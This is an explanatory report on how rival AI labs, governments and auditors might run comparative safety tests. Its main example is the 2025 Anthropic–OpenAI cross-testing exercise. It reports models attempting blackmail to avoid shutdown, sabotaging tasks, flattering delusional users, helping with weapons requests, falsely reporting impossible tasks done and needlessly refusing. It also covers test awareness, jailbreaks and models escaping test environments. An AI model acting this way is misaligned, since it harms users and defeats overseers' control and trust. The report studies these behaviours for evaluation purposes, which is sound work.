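# Who should run comparative safety testing across rival AI developers

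## What comparative safety testing is and why the choice of tester matters

Comparative safety testing means running the same safety test, under the same conditions, on AI models from several developers so that readers can compare the results. Developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testing matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because they are the most likely to help someone attack a computer network or to act against their users' wishes. Crash-test programmes do this for cars, but no organisation has an established role doing it for frontier models. The candidates include the rival labs themselves, governments, insurers, consumer organisations, hired auditors and a body set up by the industry.

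Labs have recently agreed to a good deal of outside scrutiny, but most of it covers one company at a time. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Even if two labs passed such audits, a hospital choosing between their models would not know which one is more likely to comply with a request for dangerous help.

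It is an open question who would tell the hospital. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists the designs under discussion: audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing entity, a government office that approves models before release, and evaluators based inside the companies. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) describes a competition to become the accepted evaluator and reports that some White House officials and AI executives object that the existing testing groups are too close to the top labs.

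### What a safety test can measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. It is like asking a locksmith to open a bolted door, which shows how skilled the locksmith is but not whether he burgles houses. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as deceive its user or help with a crime. A safeguard evaluation tests how well filters, refusals and monitors stop misuse, by trying to get past them.

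Safety tests can examine a model's capability, propensity or safeguards, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another. OpenAI reported findings on the first two in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (a system card is a developer's published report on its own tests of a new model). On capability, the models found software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. On propensity, they went beyond what the user intended more readily than GPT-5.5 had. On safeguards, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from GPT-5.5 across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

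A tester therefore has to know which of these a score reflects, and whether it can know depends on which version of the model it gets. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on covert influence campaigns. The "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, fell well short of running such a campaign on its own, and the fully trained version refused. A tester with only the fully trained version would have seen refusals and could not have said whether the model had any real ability to run a campaign. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues generally for reporting results both with and without safeguards, since a model may look safe only because it is weak, and the results then don't show whether its safeguards work.

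Propensity is probably the least settled of the three. In its playbook, OpenAI advises outside evaluators on capability, safeguards and comparison between models, but leaves open how they should test for misaligned tendencies.

### Why two system cards do not make a comparison

Comparing AI models by the scores in their developers' own system cards doesn't work, even for a public test with a fixed list of questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that all the big labs used for a time. People compared the labs' percentages with each other, but the labs ran the test differently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post by a researcher who also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, describes the differences. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with a planning tool, then ran Claude 4 on all 500 without it. It averaged Opus 4.6 over 25 trials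 and Opus 4.7 over 5. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks, with four trials for its o3-mini model. Google averaged Gemini 3 over ten trials and used a different set of tools.

How much this matters varies by test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that different prompts and sampling settings moved one model's score between 74% and 80% on a set of 198 science questions, which is within the noise for so small a set. On longer tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps, the surrounding software (the "scaffold" or "harness") and the token budget have far larger effects. When UK AISI let models spend 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on a simulated network attack, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Testers call drawing out a model's full behaviour "elicitation", and the model will appear less dangerous to a tester who does little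 of it.

Safety test results can also be hard to compare because labs may test different setups and grade answers differently. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for forbidden content without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in the product. This is a sensible way to examine the underlying model, but a lab that left its filters on would be measuring something different. Labs also commonly use another AI model, called a judge model, to grade the answers, and judge models differ and make mistakes. Even two "HarmBench" scores can come from different tests, as AIMS's *HarmBench* entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks shows. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to harmful requests and grades the replies with one classifier, while a Stanford leaderboard puts the same kind of request to the model directly and grades the replies with a different classifier.

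Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, often don't even share a name across developers. Anthropic relies on its own automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes the target through simulated scenarios and a second model scores the target's behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions and is scored on roughly 30 dimensions. This testing is extensive, but when Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour, it was comparing the model with Opus 5, another Anthropic model, so the result only shows readers how the company's own models rank against each other.

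Published scores can also change. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the card's scores with figures outside the same table, because policies, graders and datasets change.

None of this requires bad faith, but developers also choose which results to emphasize. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had disclosed several safety regressions, including weaker resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), but had done so quietly and under a reassuring summary. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can check little of what developers report. Holz's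 *Who checks what AI can do?* points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments, nobody outside those labs could have discovered or verified what happened.

A single tester with one written procedure would remove many of these differences, but it would still have to make judgements. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then read the successful attempts, threw out those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task, and arrived at about 6 hours. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes results hard to interpret. Apollo Research (2026), a testing organisation, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in the test and differently in use. When Apollo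 tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples. Someone has to decide whether a comparison table should count that as a clean result.

Even the choice of shared test conditions can favour one developer. A shared harness makes scores comparable, but it may understate the abilities of a model whose developer trained it for different tools. OpenAI suggests that its own open-source product, Codex CLI, could serve as the shared harness for coding tests across developers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes running each model twice, once in a standard setup and once in its developer's preferred one, and publishing both scores. This seems right where there is money and time for it.

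### Four conflicts of interest

Because the tester makes so many of these decisions, what it stands to gain matters. A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could bias the choice, conduct or reporting of a test, whether or not anyone has acted on it.

The most familiar conflict of interest is financial. A lab that grades its own model also wants to sell it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues raise the same concern about outside testers who need repeat business from the labs and so have a reason to please them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* adds that many such organisations are small, which makes them even more vulnerable to losing a client.

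A tester that sells a rival product has a conflict of interest, as when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. A rival is likely to look hard for faults, but one that expects to be tested in return also has a reason to be lenient. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

Personal conflicts come from careers, shareholdings, friendships and marriages. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Yet in 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Curi reports that the labs respond to such complaints by saying that the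 field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to the work. Both points are fair, and they explain why these conflicts are hard to avoid.

Governments can have conflicts of interest based on nationality. A government may want its own country's companies to win, buy their models for its military, or see a foreign lab as a security threat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the United States, is part of the Commerce Department, whose work includes promoting American business. A Chinese developer might reasonably question a low score from CAISI, and an American developer might reasonably question one from the Chinese government.

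### Independence and legitimacy

A tester needs more than freedom from these conflicts to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can communicate the results, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data, funding or access to the models. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over the years.

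Legitimacy is acceptance, by those tested and by the public, that a tester has the right to judge and does so fairly. Adan and colleagues leave it outside their framework as a separate matter, and METR shows why. It has no lab money to lose, and it has still failed to win over some of the officials and executives who would have to accept its verdicts. (Its independence has limits too. In the Hugging Face investigation, as Charnock and colleagues record, the outside evaluators could not query the model involved.)

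Kenya's AI Safety Institute is close to the reverse case. It belongs to the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, its staff built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The institute had official standing as an evaluator, but nobody has established whether it could have repeated the test alone.

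### Five questions for any tester

Five questions show how a testing arrangement works in practice, whether for cars or AI: who pays, who picks the version tested, who writes the test, who publishes the results, and what happens after a bad result.

Who pays for testing matters most when a single funder can end the arrangement. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that labs, which gain most from advanced AI, should perhaps pay most of the cost, but they see risks in letting labs do the testing as well. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofits that are funded jointly by labs, governments and donors, could survive the loss of any one funder, and have no labs on their boards.

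Whoever picks the version of a model to be tested can decide the outcome before the test begins. Just as a carmaker could prepare a special car for a crash test, an AI lab could submit a snapshot of its model that differs from the one it later sells. The post argues that the two should be extremely similar but acknowledges that this is hard to check. Access to the model also matters. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share one rate-limited connection to a model and hit its usage caps before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

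In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence described the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Government institutes are one alternative. They can draw on classified information about weapons, but Thurnherr and colleagues expect them to need a lot of money for it, while much of the expertise is in the private sector. In test writing, Adan and colleagues separate the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the power to contribute questions under rules that others have set.

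What gets published can range from nothing to a full report. For evaluators who work inside a lab, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings, and the evaluator would state whether any cut affects the conclusions. Publication rules matter more in a comparison, because a lab that can veto publication can remove itself from the ranking and leave readers to guess why.

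The consequences of a bad result vary just as widely. A tester might have nobody to tell, or might be able to go to a senior employee, the company's board or a government. Buyers might go elsewhere, or a regulator might block the release. Sometimes very little happens. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

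## The 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its own tests on two of Anthropic's. Each company published its own report on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the project the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing". The scores are for models that are now long out of date, but the way the labs ran the exercise still bears on whether competitors should test each other's models.

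### Models, access and choice of tests

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Like o3 and o4-mini, the two Claude models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI also ran some tests on them with this feature off.

Each lab tested the other's models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some safeguards that OpenAI describes as "model-external", such as filters that would have blocked the test requests, but kept the refusals trained into its models. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app with all their protections running.

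The labs tested only models they had already released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, too late to be included in the tests but before the reports came out. In its report, OpenAI answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5.

Each company picked its own tests. OpenAI tested whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict, how well it resists manipulation, how often it invents facts, and whether it deceives. Anthropic looked mainly at what a model might do when free to act, such as help a criminal, flatter a deluded user or sabotage a task. Each lab also ran its own models through its tests, so each report compares the two companies' models. But the two reports don't produce a single ranking, because, as heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out, the labs' tests were too different for readers to compare the reports directly.

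Each company evidently saw the other's results before publication. OpenAI's report already had a section on what OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's testing, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's findings had informed it about its own models' limitations. OpenAI's description of the method includes no rule for what a company could do with this advance notice, such as whether it could ask the other to soften or drop a finding.

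### Cooperation with misuse, and sycophancy

In Anthropic's tests, agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models under test, and an investigator agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand that gave a model both a motive and an opportunity to do harm. These details come from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report.

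The models differed most clearly in how readily they cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. Accounts differ on how much persuasion this took. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, a direct request was often nearly enough, while heise describes a good deal of repetition and flimsy excuses, such as claiming to do research to prevent harm. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, though not always, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

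OpenAI's o3 did best in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found it better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it measured, but o3 also refused some requests needlessly. In a set of extreme edge cases, it refused inappropriately about 4% of the time, the highest rate of any model, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models ranked differently on sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. All of them showed some. The worrying cases involved simulated users with paranoid or delusional beliefs. A model would push back at first and later start to confirm the beliefs. Anthropic saw this most often in its own Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

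The two labs' models differed little in some of the more dramatic behaviour. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running when given a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive. Every model sometimes reported large-scale crime by the organisation it worked for, Claude Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. In a test of subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often, but mostly because they were better at long tasks in general, so raw scores would have ranked the models largely by competence. After Anthropic allowed for this, o4-mini looked relatively effective.

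After the exercise, Anthropic was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control from any of the models, but was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy from all of them except o3. Newspaper coverage had a different emphasis. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* grouped terror planning, bomb recipes and dark-web shopping under one heading, although it noted that the labs had loosened the guardrails.

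### Instruction hierarchy and jailbreaks

An instruction hierarchy sets which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The developer's built-in rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. In one test of this, OpenAI gave models a secret password and then tried to trick them into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score of 1.000. In a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best reasoning models.

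OpenAI also tested longer conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of its standing instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the others. OpenAI's examples show how much these scores depend on who writes the marking scheme. In one conversation, the model had been told to speak only in poems. When the user's friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction, every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test counted this as a failure, but OpenAI sensibly said that readers should see it as a success.

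A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for about 1,200 prompts per model. Its main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so that many easy refusals could not hide a few bad failures. All four reasoning models were generally robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak.

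OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models on this test. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the judge model, which tended to pass only blunt refusals. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asks how to disguise his reasons for turning tenants away. The judge passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which set out lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to apply them to everyone. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, and OpenAI reported them even though they had favoured its own models.

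The manual reading also turned up false positives for safety, in which the Claude models resisted requests translated into less widely spoken languages, apparently because they did not understand them.

### How the treatment of refusals changes the ranking

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI tested for hallucinations by asking for details about real people, such as their birth dates and spouses, and by asking short questions with a single correct answer. It switched off web browsing because models that can look things up get nearly everything right on these tests.

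The two families behaved very differently. The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, and so made few errors. OpenAI's models nearly always attempted the short questions, which gave them more right answers and many more wrong ones. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models but also hallucinated more. (The best performer on those questions was the older GPT-4o, so the split did not run neatly between the labs.)

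Which lab did better depends on how much a refusal counts against a model. On the short questions, OpenAI found that o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and differed mainly in how often they answered. Take two hypothetical models that are each right half the time when they answer. A cautious one that answers 30 questions out of 100 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answers all 100 gets 50 right and 50 wrong.

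| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Ready model | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers count as failures | 15 failures | 50 failures | Cautious |
| Wrong answers and refusals both count as failures | 85 failures | 50 failures | Ready |
| Share of given answers that are right | 50% | 50% | Tie |

A tester could also choose a rule in between. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that answers n questions and gets a share p of them right then scores n × [p − k(1 − p)]. The part in square brackets is positive when k is below p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and negative when k is above it. So if two models have the same ratio, the one that answers more questions scores higher when k is below that ratio, and the more cautious one scores higher when k is above it. The choice of k therefore determines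 the ranking, even though both models' answers are equally reliable. Someone checking a drug dose would want a larger k than someone doing a crossword.

OpenAI's published figures show the same reversal between Anthropic's own two models. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the time and was right on 25% of those it answered. Opus 4 declined 62% and was right on half of the rest. Out of 100 such questions, Sonnet 4 would get about 5 right and 14 wrong, and Opus 4 would get 19 right and 19 wrong. Sonnet 4 is safer if only errors matter, but Opus 4 is better if correct answers count too.

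OpenAI said it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer when a model is unsure. But in its summary of findings, it wrote that the Claude models' refusals limited their usefulness and recommended "specific attention" to the problem in future. That is a fair reading of the data, but a company whose own models refused often might have described the refusals differently.

The distinction between an answer and a refusal was unclear. When asked for the title of the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, Sonnet 4 replied that it had no reliable information, which counted as a refusal. Opus 4 replied that the video was hard to identify because some early ones had disappeared, and the grader accepted this as correct. A model's tendency to refuse can also vary between tests. OpenAI's factual questions seldom led o3 to refuse, but Anthropic found it the model most prone to needless refusals.

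### Tests built at home

Both labs mostly used their own existing tests. OpenAI ran its internal evaluations "with minimal adjustments" and warned readers against sweeping claims. It said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because it had different access to its own models and knew them much better than Anthropic's.

A test that a lab has developed on its own models is biased when used to compare them with a rival's. For OpenAI's longer conversations, human testers had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to Claude. The prompts therefore target weaknesses in OpenAI's models and may miss Claude's. OpenAI said it expected Claude's strong results for this reason. The bias can also favor the lab that developed the test, since it can train its next model to fix whatever problems the test keeps finding, and its rival has not had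 that chance. I don't think an outsider could work out which effect was larger.

OpenAI and Apollo Research had also designed the 13 scenarios that tested for scheming, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal, nearly all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model, averaged the rates of deception, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The rates were highest for o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on, and lowest for o3 and Sonnet 4.

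Unfamiliarity with the other lab's product also made the results less accurate. Anthropic had built most of its testing software around plain text, against OpenAI's advice for its API, and acknowledged that this may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some of Anthropic's tests also rely on writing the opening words of a model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do.

OpenAI tried to test the models under equal conditions, which understated how well its own models hold up in actual use. Its API has a separate field, which Claude's lacks, for instructions from the business deploying the model, so OpenAI left that field empty. In a test where the model had to tutor a pupil in maths without giving away the answer, filling the field raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75.

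### Judge models that favour their own family

Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and said that this could introduce bias. One such bias is self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to rate its own answers, or those of closely related models, above equally good answers from other sources.

Researchers have tested older models for a bias towards their own writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and an early Claude model gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were too limited to show that self-preference caused the differences. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and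 Feng studied whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew.

Claude did much of the scoring in the 2025 exercise, yet o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 overall, so the scoring doesn't seem to have been badly biased toward Claude. Self-preference might still have narrowed o3's lead. Scoring the same transcripts again with another company's model would test this.

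Anthropic later ran a similar check on a different test, which measures whether a model treats opposing political views even-handedly. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that a Claude model had already graded. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, a Meta model that belongs to neither judge's family. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Judges can therefore disagree without favouritism because they interpret the marking scheme differently, and errors from either cause can change a ranking.

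### The dispute over access to Claude

While the two companies were preparing their reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The news came out on 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the reports were published. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) says Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. An Anthropic spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, according to an extract from Wired's original report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

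OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, American Bazaar reports. An OpenAI spokesperson called this "industry standard" and said the company respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception allowed testing to continue, but it would be hard to enforce. A company that compares the safety of a rival's model with its own learns something useful for building its next product, and it may learn about coding through the same access. The rival then has to decide which requests count as safety work. The tester therefore depends on a competitor's goodwill to finish the tests or to repeat them a year later.

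### What has happened since

The labs do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* had published the 2025 findings but none from a second round as of July 2026. The companies did discuss a second round in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each lab API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Each lab would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

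The talks stopped at the contract stage, and neither company has publicly said why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests three possible reasons. Testing shows a competitor where a model fails. It also produces outputs that the competitor could use to train a cheaper imitation, which would explain the promise about data. And once a rival has warned a lab in writing about a danger, the lab faces greater legal liability if it releases the model anyway. These are informed guesses, but the last point is a problem for any voluntary scheme, because a company can avoid creating that written record by not taking part.

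Since the 2025 exercise, Elon Musk has proposed that rivals review each other's models, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

System cards still don't let readers compare the labs, as Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 showed, but Anthropic has kept testing its rivals' models without a reciprocal arrangement. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to set up test situations for other models. In December it released Bloom, which generates tests for a behaviour the user specifies. A second version of Petri, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, new results for recent frontier models and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Because the tools are open, anyone who doubts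 a comparison can rerun it with a different judge model, which outsiders can't do with a lab's private tests.

The largest of these comparisons by number of companies came in July 2026, when Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers: itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The researchers looked for serious misbehaviour and described four kinds, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Six of the 14 models they name are Anthropic's. The comparison covered far more of the industry than the 2025 exercise did, but Anthropic chose the models, wrote the scenarios and published the results, and no other lab was testing Claude in return.

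## The proposal that rival labs review each other's models before release

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only ones that were already released. Elon Musk has proposed that labs test each other's models before release, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so his company would review rivals' models and have its own reviewed by them.

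### What Musk proposed

Musk described the idea in an interview with *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the leading companies would hold a call about safety and security every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company flagged a problem and the developer was not working on it. Musk doubted that officials who don't build frontier models could judge whether one was fit for release, and thought that "competitors can keep each other honest". He also wanted Chinese developers to take part, with the labs reporting risks to both Washington and Beijing, according to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026).

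Musk gave more detail in mid-September by video link to the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. Each lab, he said, already has a "test harness", meaning a set of tests for whether a model will help make biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. A developer would give its rivals API access before release so that they could run such tests. If the developer left a problem unresolved, a rival could declare publicly that the release was unsafe, as 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026) reports. Musk expected the threat of lawsuits to enforce the system, saying that if a lab released a model after such a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

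Accounts differ on whose tests the labs would run. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared test harness, while in the Chinese transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, each company brings its own. A shared harness would put every model through the same test and could produce one comparison, whereas eight labs using their own harnesses would produce eight, each by a company that sells one of the products being compared.

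Musk told the summit that Congress might eventually create a regulator, but that peer review could start at once.

### How other labs responded

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", Ehsan reports. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. It also sells AI to banks, hospitals and governments that might pay more for models an outsider has checked.

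The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a different kind of outside review, by independent evaluators. In a September essay calling for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered these evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment.

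Musk posted "Dario is right" about the essay, but later said he agreed with Amodei about the danger, not necessarily the remedy. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) adds that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a more relaxed view at the same summit. Huang considers AI safety an engineering problem and would rather build the technology safely than slow the industry down.

The personal feud between Musk and Altman is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. Musk said in July that he would talk to Altman if he had to, and in October Altman called Musk a "bully" but said he would "of course" still work with him (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'*). The commercial obstacles are larger. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show each other unreleased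 models, and xAI is not a member. Even the testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 excluded unreleased models.

### The case for rivals as testers

Rival labs have the skill to review each other's models. Their staff have trained similar models, seen them fail and built tests for those failures, and few people outside the labs have done all three. The labs also have the computing power for long tests. They have a motive that a hired auditor lacks, because a lab gains if it finds a serious fault in a competitor's product.

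Musk himself mostly argued that developers miss flaws in their own models. He compared a developer to a writer who can no longer see the errors in a manuscript and needs someone else to proofread it. He also worried that labs tune their models to particular tests, so that a model learns to pass without becoming safer. A rival's unfamiliar tests would be harder to prepare for.

Musk's precedent was less apt. He pointed to the American film industry, which introduced its own ratings to keep government censors away. The industry's trade association runs the ratings board, and the raters are parents who don't work for the studios, so studios don't rate each other's films. This self-regulation through a common body is closer to what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September than to Musk's plan.

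### Trade secrets and contract terms

A lab that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns what the competitor is about to sell, how good it is and where its safeguards fail. Ehsan argues that this disclosure puts the developer at an immediate disadvantage, while everyone shares the safety benefit, so a lab could believe in cross-testing and still refuse it on its lawyers' advice.

A lab testing a rival's model could train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Musk's answer was that this would be visible in the logs. The assurance is awkward coming from him, because he testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*. grandeaihub-digest (2026) adds that he had authorised this use.

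Logs would probably reveal crude copying, since a lab that wanted training data would send far more requests than a safety test needs. Copying through a small number of well-chosen questions would be harder to detect, because a test of whether a model can write an exploit may look identical to an attempt to learn how it writes one. Logs also can't show what the tester's engineers remember when they go back to their own product. A lab could keep its testing staff apart from its product teams, but its competitor would have to trust it to do so.

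The tester's secrets would leak to the developer too. If the tester sends its questions through the developer's API, the developer can read them and train its next model to answer them well. Musk suggested making the testing tools open source, which would remove the secrecy problem and let outsiders check the results. But it would also let every lab prepare for the tests, which he wanted to prevent by using unfamiliar ones. A sensible compromise would be to publish the software but hold back some of the questions until after the model's release.

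Contract terms are easier to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. Read strictly, a lab could breach these terms by finding a weakness in a rival's model and then fixing the same weakness in its own, even though such fixes are desirable. The labs could sign a separate testing contract that allows safety fixes, bans training on the outputs and sets a date for deleting them.

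### Delay and antitrust law

Early access gives a competitor advance notice of a launch. The competitor could then bring forward its own launch, or delay the other company's by raising a vague concern on the last day of the review. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before Musk's July interview, so even two weeks could matter commercially.

Fixed deadlines would limit the harm. Reviewers might have to report serious findings within the first week, and the review would end on a set day whether or not they had finished. Musk's plan would give no rival a veto, but a public warning could work as one if it exposes the developer to large damages in court, and a short review leaves little time to check whether the warning is right.

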